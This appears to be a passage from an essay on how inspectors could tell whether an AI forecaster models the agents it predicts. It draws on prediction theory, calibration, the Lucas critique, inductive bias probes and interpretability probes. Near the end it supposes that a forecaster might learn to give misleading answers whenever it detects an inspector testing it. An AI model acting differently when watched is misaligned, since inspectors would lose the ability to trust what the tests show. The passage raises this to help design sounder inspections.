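A forecaster needs only those two numbers. Like the biased coin, this market has one causal state, so the forecaster does not need to remember previous days. Even if the traders were all brilliant and had elaborate reasons for every purchase, those two numbers would still give the best forecast available from past totals. Knowing one trader's decision in advance would lower the standard deviation only from 15.81 to 15.80, and knowing the decisions of 100 traders would lower it only to 15.

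This changes if we add a trader that dominates the market by buying either 1,000 shares or none, each with probability 0.5. The mean rises to 1,000 and the standard deviation to about 500, but these numbers now describe the total poorly, because it is always near 500 or near 1,500. Knowing the large trader's decision would reduce the standard deviation from 500 to 16. Almost all the accuracy a forecaster could gain now comes from predicting this one agent, so it has to track whatever influences the agent's choice. That takes only one bit if the large trader buys whenever the price fell the day before, but the forecaster may need to follow a month-long plan if the trader is carrying one out against its rivals.

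Many small traders can have the same effect if their decisions are correlated. With a correlation of 0.01 between every pair of traders, the standard deviation for the original 1,000 rises from 16 to 52. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to 159, and if all of them always make the same choice, it is 500. A market with thousands of AI traders might contain only a few independent decision-makers if most run on the same few models. An inspector would need to know how many separate decisions affect the price, which a count of accounts would not show.

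### Nearly perfect forecasts need much less

Real forecasters make errors, and allowing for even small ones weakens the argument considerably. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) studies forecasters that look only at the most recent observations and predict from what usually followed the same sequence in the past. If the past carries I bits of information about the future, the last ℓ observations are enough to bring the average error within I/ℓ bits of the best possible forecast.

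Suppose that an agent has 1,024 possible internal states, that its next state depends only on its current one, and that the forecaster sees only its outputs. The agent's past outputs can then carry at most 10 bits of information about its future outputs, because log₂ 1,024 = 10. A forecaster that uses the last 100 outputs can predict the next one with an average error of no more than 0.1 bits per step, even if the agent's behaviour depends on events from long before. For some strategies, however, no fixed window of past outputs is enough for perfect prediction. *Memory depth of finite state machine strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2019) gives the example of Fortress-3, a small machine whose next move can depend on moves arbitrarily far back.

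The proof relies on the fact that when the forecaster predicts an output badly, that output must reveal information about the past that the forecaster lacked. The past holds only 10 bits of useful information, so there can't be many such errors before the window contains nearly all of it.

Sharan and colleagues conclude that learning a model of this kind is enough for financial prediction, whatever long-range patterns the market contains. That supports the idea that a forecaster could do well on forecast A without representing any trader. But the method needs an enormous amount of data. With two possible outputs per step, a window of 100 steps can contain any of 2^100 (about 10^30) sequences, and the forecaster has to learn what follows each one that matters. Sharan and colleagues also show that, under a plausible assumption about which problems are hard for computers, no efficient method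 can predict some processes with hidden states using much less data.

If a forecaster of modest size, trained on modest data, predicts a complicated agent almost perfectly, it probably hasn't memorised what follows every sequence, and it is more likely to be using a compact representation of the agent's state. This evidence is not conclusive, because the result about data holds only for some processes and real agents may be easier to predict.

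Average error can also hide the most important failures. A coding agent might behave routinely in 999 steps out of 1,000 and delete a user's backups in the other one. A forecaster that uses only this rate, giving deletion a 0.1% chance at every step, would do only 0.011 bits per step worse on average than one that predicts exactly when the deletions will happen. Sharan and colleagues make the same complaint about language prediction, where most of a model's score comes from easy words, and suggest scoring forecasters only at selected moments. For forecast C, those would be the moments when the agent's choice depends on something that a tally does not record.

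### Complex predictors

Another argument that accurate forecasters must model agents is based on complexity. Powerful agents are complicated, so perhaps anything that predicts them must be equally complicated and contain much the same machinery. A theorem in Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) seems to support the claim about equal complexity. Legg measured the complexity of a binary sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and counted a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes about it. He proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have complexity of at least about n.

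For any predictor, the proof constructs a program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each symbol it predicts. The predictor is therefore wrong about every symbol in the resulting sequence. The program is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it adds just one instruction. So any predictor with complexity far below n fails on at least one sequence of complexity below n.

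An inspector can learn very little from this about any particular agent. The theorem concerns a predictor that can learn to predict every sequence up to some complexity, but a forecaster needs to predict only the agents it meets. Legg also shows that a very simple predictor can learn some arbitrarily complex sequences. If a long random string is followed by zeros forever, a predictor that always outputs 0 is right from then on. An agent might likewise have a complicated history and then settle into a routine.

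Legg's other result is even less favourable to the argument from complexity. One short, fixed program can learn to predict any sequence that some program can generate in fewer than 2^n steps for the nth symbol. The outputs of any deterministic agent that responds in practical time meet this condition, provided they don't depend on unpredictable inputs. After n observations, the short program runs every program of length up to n for 2^(n+1) steps each and keeps those whose output matches the observations. After 30 observations, this could take about 4.6 × 10^18 steps, so nobody could use the method for long.

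Whether the ban covers this short program depends on how it makes its predictions. Given enough time, it runs a huge number of programs, including one that generates the agent's behaviour. If that one reproduces the agent's reasoning, the predictor is simulating the agent, even though its own code is short and contains no information about any agent. A predictor's complexity is therefore a poor guide to whether it simulates an agent, since a short program can run a full simulation of a mind and an extremely long one can be just a table of past prices.

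### Predicting a text and writing it

Language models such as OpenAI's GPT series learn mostly by predicting the next fragment of text, much of it written by people. Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that such a model can become more capable than those people, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. His best example is a list on a web page in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The writer can choose 89 and 97, multiply them, and put 8,633 first. A predictor that sees 8,633 has to factor it to know that 89 comes next. No published method can do this in a practical amount of time for the product of two well-chosen primes with several hundred digits each, although any computer can multiply them almost instantly.

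Yudkowsky gives other examples, such as the results section of a scientific paper, which reports what happened in the world, and the mistakes people make without trying, which a predictor has to anticipate. He concludes that GPTs face a harder task than being a human, and he would be surprised if they ended up thinking as humans do.

A forecaster can predict an agent's output very accurately because it understands the subject the agent is dealing with, which weakens the link between accuracy and having a model of the agent. If someone writes a list of primes, a perfect predictor of that list must contain some way of factoring numbers, which the writer never needed, and it may contain almost nothing about the writer. Similarly, a forecaster might correctly predict when an AI company will release a model by knowing when a new data centre will open, without representing what anyone at the company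 wants.

Predicting and generating can also differ in very small systems. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics* (2026) treats prediction as equivalent to reproduction, and so defines the memory in a process's causal states as the minimum needed to reproduce it. In *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017) show that generating a process can take less memory than predicting it. For example, if a coin repeats its last result 51% of the time, a predictor must always remember that result, which takes one bit. A generator can toss a fresh, fair coin 98% of the time and copy the previous result the other 2%, so it needs to store a result only when the next one will be a copy. On average this takes about 0.16 bits, and Ruebeck and colleagues find generators that use even less. The predictor needs more because the results don't show which of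 them were copied. A forecaster's memory can therefore be larger than that of the thing it predicts, and organised differently.

Christiano, replying under Yudkowsky's essay, agreed that GPTs should be thought of as predictors but asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting it. The training task does not settle this. One test is to ask the model to predict how a news story will turn out, and separately to predict a person reasoning step by step about the same story. If the second method gives better answers, part of the model's ability comes from reproducing human steps of thought. Christiano expected each method to be better in some respects, because a model also has a lot of unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack.

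This is more relevant to whether a forecaster breaks the ban than any measure of accuracy. But even a clear result would need careful interpretation for forecast B. A forecaster that does best when it writes out an analyst's reasoning depends on a prediction of the analyst, who is not a powerful agent. It would break the ban only if the predicted reasoning also represented the company and its AI systems, which it very well might.

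Christiano also doubted that the difficulty of a task reveals much about a system that does the task imperfectly. Suppose two players play rock-paper-scissors, and each sees the other's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a program can win a third of its games without learning anything about codes, because random play does just as well. Similarly, predicting a superintelligence perfectly might require something extraordinary, but a forecaster that does slightly better than chance may just have detected a habit.

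The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the comparison with humans doesn't work, because human brains also try to predict their sensory input, and in the limit that task is as hard as predicting all text. In Kulveit's view, what matters is cognitive economy, meaning how a system uses its limited computing power. A system trained to make a prediction may still be unable to make it, just as some people want to predict lottery numbers and cannot. Kulveit argued that the most efficient way to predict a person's systematic errors is often to emulate the process that produces them, while random errors are not worth the effort.

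Kulveit's argument gives an enforcer some idea of where to look for emulation. A forecaster under pressure to be accurate is most likely to emulate an agent when the agent's reasoning is regular, affects the forecaster's score and takes little compute to reproduce. Emulating a much more capable agent step by step will usually take too much compute, so the forecaster will have to rely on regularities in the agent's behaviour or on the logic of its situation. This is mildly reassuring about distant superintelligences, but less so about rival AI systems of similar ability. It is not reassuring about a forecaster that contains a rough version of the agent's goals, because that could take very little compute.

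Reviewers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* made two further criticisms that seem right. They said the essay supports a claim about the training task, while its title makes a claim about what GPTs are. They also said the question has become less relevant because developers now train their models on synthetic data and human feedback as well.

### Guarantees against any opponent

The arguments so far concern what a forecaster needs to predict a given agent well. There are also mathematical results on what a forecaster can achieve against every agent, including one that knows the forecaster's method and wants it to fail.

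If the forecaster follows a fixed rule with no randomness, an opponent that knows the rule can always make its forecasts badly wrong. The opponent makes the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and prevents it otherwise, so the event happens in every round with a forecast of 30% and in no round with a forecast of 70%. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), proved that a forecaster can avoid this by choosing its forecasts partly at random. In the long run it will be calibrated against any opponent, meaning that events it gives a 30% chance will happen about 30% of the time. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and everything that has happened so far, but not the random choice for the current round. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, note that the guarantee fails if the opponent can see that choice too.

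*Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (2010) credits Dean Foster with a short proof, published in 1999, that derives calibration from an older theorem about repeated games. A simple procedure based on the same idea uses 101 possible forecasts, from 0% to 100%. For each one, the forecaster tracks how many more or fewer events have happened than predicted. The forecast of 0% can never have been too high and the forecast of 100% can never have been too low, so there must be two neighbouring forecasts where the lower has not been too high and the upper has not been too low. The forecaster picks randomly between these two.

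Suppose the two neighbouring forecasts are 40%, which has had 6 events too many, and 41%, which has had 3 too few. The forecaster chooses 40% with probability 1/3 and 41% with probability 2/3. If the event happens, either the total for 40% gets worse or the total for 41% gets better. If it doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. When error is measured by the squares of the totals, the expected gains and losses almost cancel in both cases, so the opponent can't increase the error much.

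This forecaster consists of 101 running totals and a source of random numbers. It would be calibrated against a superintelligence that could not foresee the forecaster's random choices. Nothing in it could represent a goal or a belief, so good calibration by itself is no evidence that a forecaster models the agent it predicts.

The guarantee becomes useful only after many forecasts. According to *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), the average error in Foster and Vohra's result shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), where T is the number of forecasts. Ignoring a constant factor, this gives an error of about 0.1 after 1,000 forecasts and 0.01 after a million. Mathematicians are still working out the best possible rate, most recently in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026).

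Calibration is also much weaker than accuracy. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right. Another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, because it rains on half of the days when the second one says 50%. The first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25, where the score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, and lower is better. The alternating weather has two causal states, and the scores differ because the second forecaster does not distinguish them.

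A related theory, prediction with expert advice, does guarantee accuracy, but only relative to a set of "experts", which can be any methods of prediction. The forecaster consults them all and gives each a weight that shrinks when that expert does badly. The forecaster's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. With N experts, T rounds and a loss of at most 1 per round, a standard version of the method keeps the expected regret below √(T ln N / 2), whatever the opponent does.

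How well a forecaster predicts a tit-for-tat player depends on its choice of experts. Suppose it has three, which predict "always cooperates", "always defects" and "copies the opponent's last move". Over 10,000 rounds it will make at most about 74 more mistakes, on average, than the best of them, and the third makes none after the first round. Without the third expert, the guarantee still holds but is nearly useless, because both remaining experts are wrong in about 5,000 rounds if the player's opponent defects half the time. The forecaster becomes accurate only when one of its experts keeps track of the player's one bit of memory. The combined method can therefore be as harmless as a set of tallies or as objectionable as a simulation of the agent, depending on what the experts do, and the regret formula is the same either way.

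Behaviour that looks strategic isn't enough to show modelling either. Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibration and Correlated Equilibrium*, considered players who make calibrated forecasts of each other's moves and then choose the best reply. Over time, their joint play approaches a correlated equilibrium, a pattern in which no player could do better by departing from its assigned moves. Each player could seem to have worked out the others' intentions while using a procedure like the one with 101 totals.

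The most useful figure for judging a track record is the margin between the forecaster's score and the best score that purely statistical forecasts can reach on the same events with the same data. The earlier coding agent asked permission only when a directory had no backup. A forecaster that always predicts 50% for this agent gets a Brier score of 0.25, while one that takes backups into account could score 0. The margin of 0.25 shows that the better forecaster distinguishes the two kinds of directory. But a simple rule about backups would get the same score as an inference about what the agent is trying to protect, so the margin disappears once the statistical forecasts include that rule.

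## Testing the forecaster from outside by changing the agents' circumstances

A forecaster that follows a rule about backups and one that infers what a coding agent wants to protect may stop making the same forecasts once something the agent cares about changes. An inspector can therefore make such a change, or wait for one, and see whether a given forecaster anticipates the agent's response. Economists have argued about this kind of test for decades because governments want to know how people will respond to untried policies.

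### The Lucas critique

The large economic models of the early 1970s consisted of equations fitted to past data. To compare two policies, economists put each one into the same equations and calculated the results. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that this could not work because the equations summarise the decisions of people and companies, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do. When policy changes, their expectations change, so they decide differently and the equations stop holding. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

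The standard approach described the economy by an equation of the form

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, ε_t)

where y is the state of the economy, x is policy, ε is chance, and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. Lucas replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ is the rule the government follows when it sets policy. An economist who estimates θ under one rule and then simulates another is using the wrong numbers. More data from the old rule would not help, because it would only make the estimate of the old θ more precise.

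Economists call an equation a reduced form if it only summarises how observed quantities have moved together. A structural model describes decision-makers' goals and constraints and derives their behaviour from them. Economists often use structural models to evaluate hypothetical new policies (Todd and Wolpin, 2023). The distinction is older than Lucas. In *Measurement Without Theory*, Koopmans (1947) criticised a book on business cycles for measuring the combined effects of people's actions while ignoring how people decide. He compared the book to the work of Kepler, who found the shapes of the planets' orbits, and thought economics also needed something like Newton's laws, which explain those shapes.

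The best-known case is the Phillips curve, a pattern in the data in which higher inflation went with lower unemployment. The main models implied that a government could keep unemployment low permanently by accepting more inflation. In Lucas's account, sellers see their own prices before they know the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, sellers partly mistake this for higher demand for their own goods and produce more. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a percent. If sellers expect 2% inflation and get 4%, output is 1% above its trend. But if inflation stays at 4%, sellers come to expect it, and output returns to trend. A forecast using a relation estimated while sellers still expected 2% would wrongly show output staying 1% above trend.

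According to Lucas, fitted Phillips curves roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation then under way, but not the unfavourable shift in the curve that followed. Some Keynesian economists attributed the rise in both unemployment and inflation in the 1970s mainly to other causes, so the case is not conclusive.

Lucas's example of an investment tax credit shows how large the error can be. Earlier researchers had estimated the effect of a credit on companies' purchases of equipment by assuming that companies would expect it to be permanent. If they expect it to end soon, they have a reason to buy now. Let q be the chance that a credit starts next year when there is none, and p the chance that an existing credit continues. With a cost of capital r and a depreciation rate δ, introducing the credit has a larger effect than the permanent-credit estimate by a factor of

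(1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)) / (r + δ)

With r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15, a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts one year (q = 0.2, p = 0) gives a factor of about 4.5. A credit that also lasts only one year, but returns almost every time it lapses, gives about 7. Lucas thought that allowing for slower investment would reduce these figures somewhat.

Lucas did not deny that the fitted models forecast well from one quarter to the next. When the models kept erring in the same direction, forecasters adjusted the equations, which kept the forecasts close to actual outcomes but explained nothing about how people decide. Similar adjustments could mislead an inspector, because a forecaster that updates quickly will soon be accurate again after any change. The inspector should therefore score the first forecasts after a change separately.

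### How often the relations really break

Lucas showed that such relations can break, but economists have found much less evidence that they often do. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected the articles in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a quantitative review, found that the apparent support disappeared once it discounted models of questionable design.

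Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, offers an explanation for why many reduced forms had stayed stable even though the US central bank seems to have changed its rule for setting interest rates over the preceding decades. Rudebusch generated artificial data from a model in which people look ahead and the central bank's rule shifts by about as much as it had in reality, then fitted a reduced form to the data. The Lucas critique holds in this artificial economy by construction, but the fitted equation remained largely stable because the policy shifts were modest and the equation was not very sensitive to them. Jesper Lindé had found significant shifts in a similar exercise in 2001, though Rudebusch argued that Lindé's model of the economy was less realistic.

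Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, called the empirical record of structural models "at best, mixed", because economic data had yielded few stable structural quantities. Rust, in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, warns that there may be no quantities that stay the same under every policy. A forecaster could therefore contain a genuine model of an agent and still mispredict the agent's response to a change in circumstances.

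A small change will therefore often fail to distinguish a forecaster that represents an agent's goals from one that extends past patterns, so the inspector needs a large change that clearly affects what the agent gains from each choice. The agent also has to know about the change. Lucas held that outsiders can predict people's responses only when both sides share a view of what is changing.

### A trader who pays a fee

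Suppose a trader can buy one share each day. The share's value to the trader is random each day, and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The trader buys whenever this value exceeds the exchange's fee, so at a fee of f the probability of buying is 1 − f/10. The trader buys 90% of the time at a fee of 1 and 60% of the time at a fee of 4.

One forecaster knows only how often the trader bought in the past, and another knows the trader's rule. As long as the fee stays at 1, both give a 90% chance that the trader will buy, so their track records are identical.

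The exchange then raises the fee to 4. The first forecaster still says 90%. Log loss, a standard score for forecasts, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so lower is better. The first forecaster's expected loss is

−(0.6 ln 0.9 + 0.4 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.98 nats

and the second forecaster, which says 60%, has an expected loss of

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67 nats.

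With a difference of 0.31 nats, the record will typically favour the second forecaster by 100 to 1 after about 15 decisions. If the fee had risen only to 1.5, the true rate would have been 85%, and reaching the same odds would have taken about 380 decisions. Rudebusch's explanation for the stable equations in economics applies here too, since small changes leave both forecasters looking almost equally good.

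The inspector also has to watch for quick updating. If the first forecaster uses only the last 20 decisions, its forecast will fall to about 75% after ten decisions at the new fee and about 60% after twenty. It will then seem to account for the fee, although it has only counted more purchases.

A more serious weakness is that a forecaster can pass the test without containing anything that stands for a trader. Suppose the exchange has changed its fee many times, and the trader bought about 95% of the time at a fee of 0.5, 80% at 2 and 70% at 3. A regression that fits a straight line to these points finds that each extra unit of fee lowers the buying rate by ten percentage points. It predicts 60% at a fee of 4, even if the fee has never been that high. The regression passes the test perfectly, although it contains only two numbers, the line's slope and intercept. Lucas made a similar observation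 about a consumer's spending. An economist could derive the right equation from a theory of how consumers plan or find it by trial and error, and it would describe the consumer equally well until the policy changed.

The inspector can respond with a different kind of change. Suppose the exchange announces that the fee is 4 today and will be 1 from tomorrow, and the trader can wait, but waiting halves whatever it would gain. If the trader's private value is v, it buys today only when v − 4 is more than (v − 1)/2. This requires v to be above 7, which happens 30% of the time. The regression still predicts 60%, because its data contain no fee that was about to fall. A forecaster that represents what the trader is trying to gain could get the right answer without having seen such an announcement. Heckman (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, likewise distinguishes applying a known policy in a new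 environment from forecasting the effects of a policy nobody has experienced, which requires a structural model with new ingredients.

But a regression trained on past announcements could learn this pattern too, just as a learned rule could explain the chimpanzees' successes. The difficulty is worse for a forecaster trained on much of the internet, because its training data probably includes many examples of buyers waiting for a sale.

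### Testing what a model learns from a few examples

Another way to test a forecaster is to teach it something new and watch how it generalises. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed such a test, the inductive bias probe, for foundation models, which are trained on a large body of data and then adapted to other tasks. Every learning system has an inductive bias, a tendency to extend limited data in some ways and not others. If a model has learned how some part of the world works, it should extend new data in ways consistent with how that part works. Despite its name, the probe does not read the network's internal activations.

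In their simplest example, the lattice, a walker moves at random along a line of up to five positions. The model learns to predict the next move from the moves so far. The walker's position is the state. Many sequences of moves end at the same position, and a model that tracks position should treat those sequences alike.

To test this, the researchers assigned each position a 0 or 1 at random and fine-tuned the model, meaning that they trained it further, on 100 sequences with these labels. They then recorded its predictions for other sequences. They repeated this with 100 such datasets, each starting from the original model, and calculated two measures:

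- Respecting state is how often the model gives the same prediction for two sequences that end in the same state.
- Distinguishing state is how often it gives different predictions for two sequences that end in different states.

Both measures are necessary because a model that answers 1 every time respects state perfectly but never distinguishes between states. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

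### The planets and the board game

In their main experiment, they trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a star. It predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had predicted that the planet would stay where it was. A hundred steps ahead, the error was about 1,000 times smaller.

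Newton's laws determine a planet's path from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on small datasets computed from these quantities. It often made similar predictions for orbits in which these quantities were very different. Its predictions also often differed between orbits in which the quantities were very similar.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force itself, and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. In one sample of solar systems, the best match was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Each of the five samples gave a different formula, and none was close to Newton's. When a simple method that was given the true state was trained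 on the same data, the search found the correct law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and 10 of the 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining values were poor. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this result is of limited use for judging a current forecaster.

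The researchers ran the full probe on the lattice and on Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing tiles on 64 squares. The models saw only lists of moves, and the state was the resulting board. Besides the transformer, they tested two older designs called RNN and LSTM and two newer ones called Mamba and Mamba-2. For the lattice with five positions, every model's top prediction was a legal move 100% of the time. For Othello, the figure was at least 99.2%. Their scores on the probe were much lower:

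| Model | Lattice, respecting state | Lattice, distinguishing state | Othello, respecting state | Othello, distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |
| Transformer with no earlier training | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |

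In Othello, learning to predict moves did not improve the transformer's score for respecting state, and it worsened its score for distinguishing states. The models seemed to be grouping boards by which moves were legal next. The transformer scored 0.458 at distinguishing different boards with the same legal moves, and 0.625 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves. A model fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often got the board wrong but still placed enough tiles correctly to give the right set of legal moves.

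The models had nevertheless learned a good deal about the board. After fine-tuning to predict which colour had more tiles, the transformer was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for an identical network with no earlier training. Models with better probe scores also tended to do better on such tasks. So the low scores show only that these models did not organise what they learned around the full board.

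### Replies and follow-ups in 2026

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the planet result to how Vafa and colleagues set up the task. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate which symbols stood for nearby positions. It only partly learned how the symbols were arranged in space, and without good distances it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues gave their transformers numerical coordinates instead and added a little noise during training to stop small errors from growing.

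What these transformers learned depended on how many past positions they were given. When a transformer was given only the last two, the researchers could read the gravitational force from its internal activations almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² for the force was only about 0.9, but the researchers could read off the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998. The first network had something like Newton's account of the orbit, while the second, which made better forecasts, had something like Kepler's.

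This weakens the claim that transformers cannot learn Newton's laws from orbits. However, Liu and colleagues looked inside their networks and did not repeat the probe, so we don't know whether the network that represented the force would have passed it. Their result is also another reason not to treat accuracy as a sign of an underlying model, since the network that fitted curves forecast better. If forecasters of agents work in a similar way, one with a long record of an agent's behaviour might do best by extending the agent's habits, and shortening that record might push it towards representing the agent's goals. This may not hold for agents, but a developer who limits a forecaster's memory to keep it simple has reason to check.

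*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) raises a different problem, that invasive adaptation can corrupt what a model has learned about physics. If so, a model could fail the probe because fine-tuning damaged it. In the Othello tests, at least, the amount of fine-tuning made little difference. The transformer's score for respecting state was 0.775 after 10 training steps and 0.714 after 500, and its score for distinguishing states rose slightly. The number of labelled examples mattered far more. Increasing it from 10 to 500 lowered the first score from 0.862 to 0.578 and raised the second from 0.363 to 0.853. An inspector should therefore report the scores for several dataset sizes.

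In a related study, *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) examined AI systems that act in simulated physical environments and are supposed to plan with a learned model of them. They found that systems could perform their tasks well even when this model predicted badly only a few steps ahead. When they removed the parts of one system that were trained on the task itself and planned with the learned model alone, performance fell sharply where the model was inaccurate. The removed parts had been compensating for the model's errors, so a part that developers call a "world model" may contribute less to a system's success than its name suggests.

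### Adapting the probe to agents

Vafa and colleagues did not test any goal-directed agents. The lattice walker moves at random, and planets have no goals. What follows is therefore a proposal for applying their method to a forecaster of agents.

The inspector would build several simple agents, so that their goals are known. Suppose one coding agent protects irreplaceable files and another finishes as fast as possible. The forecaster first learns to predict both from records of their behaviour, without being told their goals. The inspector then fine-tunes copies of the forecaster on small datasets in which the label depends only on the goal. In one dataset, every record from an agent that protects files is labelled 1 and every record from a fast agent is labelled 0. In others, the inspector assigns the labels differently.

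If the forecaster organises its knowledge around goals, it should extend the labels it has learned to records that look quite different. Suppose it has learned the label for an agent that asked before deleting a directory with no backup. It should give the same label to an agent that copied a database before changing it. A forecaster that organises its knowledge around command names would be more likely to give the label to any agent that used the delete command.

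The Othello results suggest that the inspector should include, as a control, records after which both agents would do the same thing next, such as when the only remaining task is to print a message. A forecaster that groups agents by their next action will confuse them on these records, even if it separates them well elsewhere. The inspector should also run the test on an untrained copy of the forecaster, because the fine-tuning itself might teach it to recognise goals.

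This proposal works only if somebody knows the agent's goals. Many different goals can explain the same behaviour, so a low score for a real company's AI system might just mean that the inspector guessed its goal wrongly. Like the comparison of agent and device hypotheses, the test is a poor choice for a superintelligence, because preparing it would require the forbidden modelling.

### What passing and failing show

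A forecaster that correctly predicts how an agent responds to a change must have some information about how that change affects the agent's behaviour, but this information may be as simple as the slope of a line. Correct predictions are better evidence that the forecaster has a model of the agent when they cover many different changes that matter to the agent for the same reason. For example, a higher fee, a fee that is about to fall, a tax refund and a delivery delay all affect what a trader gains from buying. If a forecaster correctly predicted the trader's response to each, a single quantity representing the trader's gain would explain this success more simply than a separate rule for each change, as in Whiten's argument about chimpanzees. A good score on the adapted probe would be similar evidence. Neither result would show whether the forecaster simulates the agent.

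A failure is good evidence that the forecast did not use an accurate model of how the agent responds to that change, but it does not show that the forecaster has no agent model, since the model might be wrong. For example, a forecaster could represent the trader as wanting to collect shares at any price but lacking the cash to buy on one day in ten. At a fee of 4, it would forecast 90%, the same as the simple count, even though it attributes a goal to the trader. A low score on the adapted probe is even weaker evidence that the forecaster has no agent model, since it may use goals when it forecasts but organise new labels around something else.

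Developers want their systems to do well in most tests, but under a ban on modelling agents, failing looks like compliance. A developer could program the forecaster to report past frequencies whenever the inspector seems to be testing it, and a capable forecaster might learn to do this by itself. The inspector should therefore compare the test results with forecasts that the developer relies on in ordinary use. If a trading firm's forecaster gives 90% in the test, but the firm places orders based on a 60% forecast on the day of a real fee rise, the failure in the test is very weak evidence of compliance.

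## Looking inside the forecaster for a model of the agent

A forecaster can give misleading answers in a test, but it still has to compute the forecasts that its developer relies on. An inspector with access to its internals can examine how it computes them. In a neural network, each layer turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Any information about an agent that affects the forecast has to pass through the activations, and researchers look for it there with probes and causal interventions.

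A probe is a small model trained to read a given quantity from another model's activations. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a forecaster represents the goals of coding agents. The inspector runs the forecaster on the records of many agents with known goals, saves its activations, and trains a probe to tell from them whether an agent aims to protect irreplaceable files or to work as fast as possible. If the probe is also right about agents that were not in its training data, information about the agents' goals is decodable from the forecaster's activations.

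A causal intervention changes some of the forecaster's activations and lets the rest of the network run as usual. In activation patching, the inspector copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose the forecaster predicts that a careful agent will ask permission before deleting something. If copying in a few activations from its run on a fast agent's record makes it predict a deletion without asking, the prediction depends on those activations. Ablation, a cruder method, sets the chosen activations to zero.

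Interventions are necessary because a network can carry information it never uses. A probe might read the time of day from a network that has processed a timestamped log, even if the time makes no difference to the forecast.

### Belief states in small transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on the output of hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit symbols as they go. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the symbols cannot be sure of the current state, and can at best keep a probability for each state and update these probabilities after every symbol. This set of probabilities is called a belief state, where the belief is the observer's rather than the process's. Belief states belong to the same theory as causal states.

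One of the processes has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points form a fractal. The transformer learned only to predict the next symbol and never had access to the hidden states. Yet when Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from its 64 activations to the belief states, the map's outputs formed the same fractal.

Another process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states imply the same probabilities for the next symbol and differ only in what they imply for later ones. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-symbol probabilities much less well (0.31). By contrast, the Othello models in the inductive bias tests tended not to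 distinguish boards that had the same legal next moves.

If the process were an agent with a few internal states, a forecaster trained on its outputs might learn to track those states in the same way. But two later studies show that an inspector could easily misread such a result.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained transformers on a process with four hidden states. A probe recovered the belief states well, but it did about as well on a network of the same design with random weights. In the medium-difficulty version, the errors were 0.0246 and 0.0247. A probe that used only the last four symbols did better than either, with an error of 0.0114. Even an untrained network carries recent inputs in its activations, and the probe can estimate the belief states from those. The fractal probably can't be explained this way, because it emerged gradually during training and disappeared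 when Shai and colleagues shuffled the belief states. Still, an inspector should always try the probe on an untrained copy of the forecaster.

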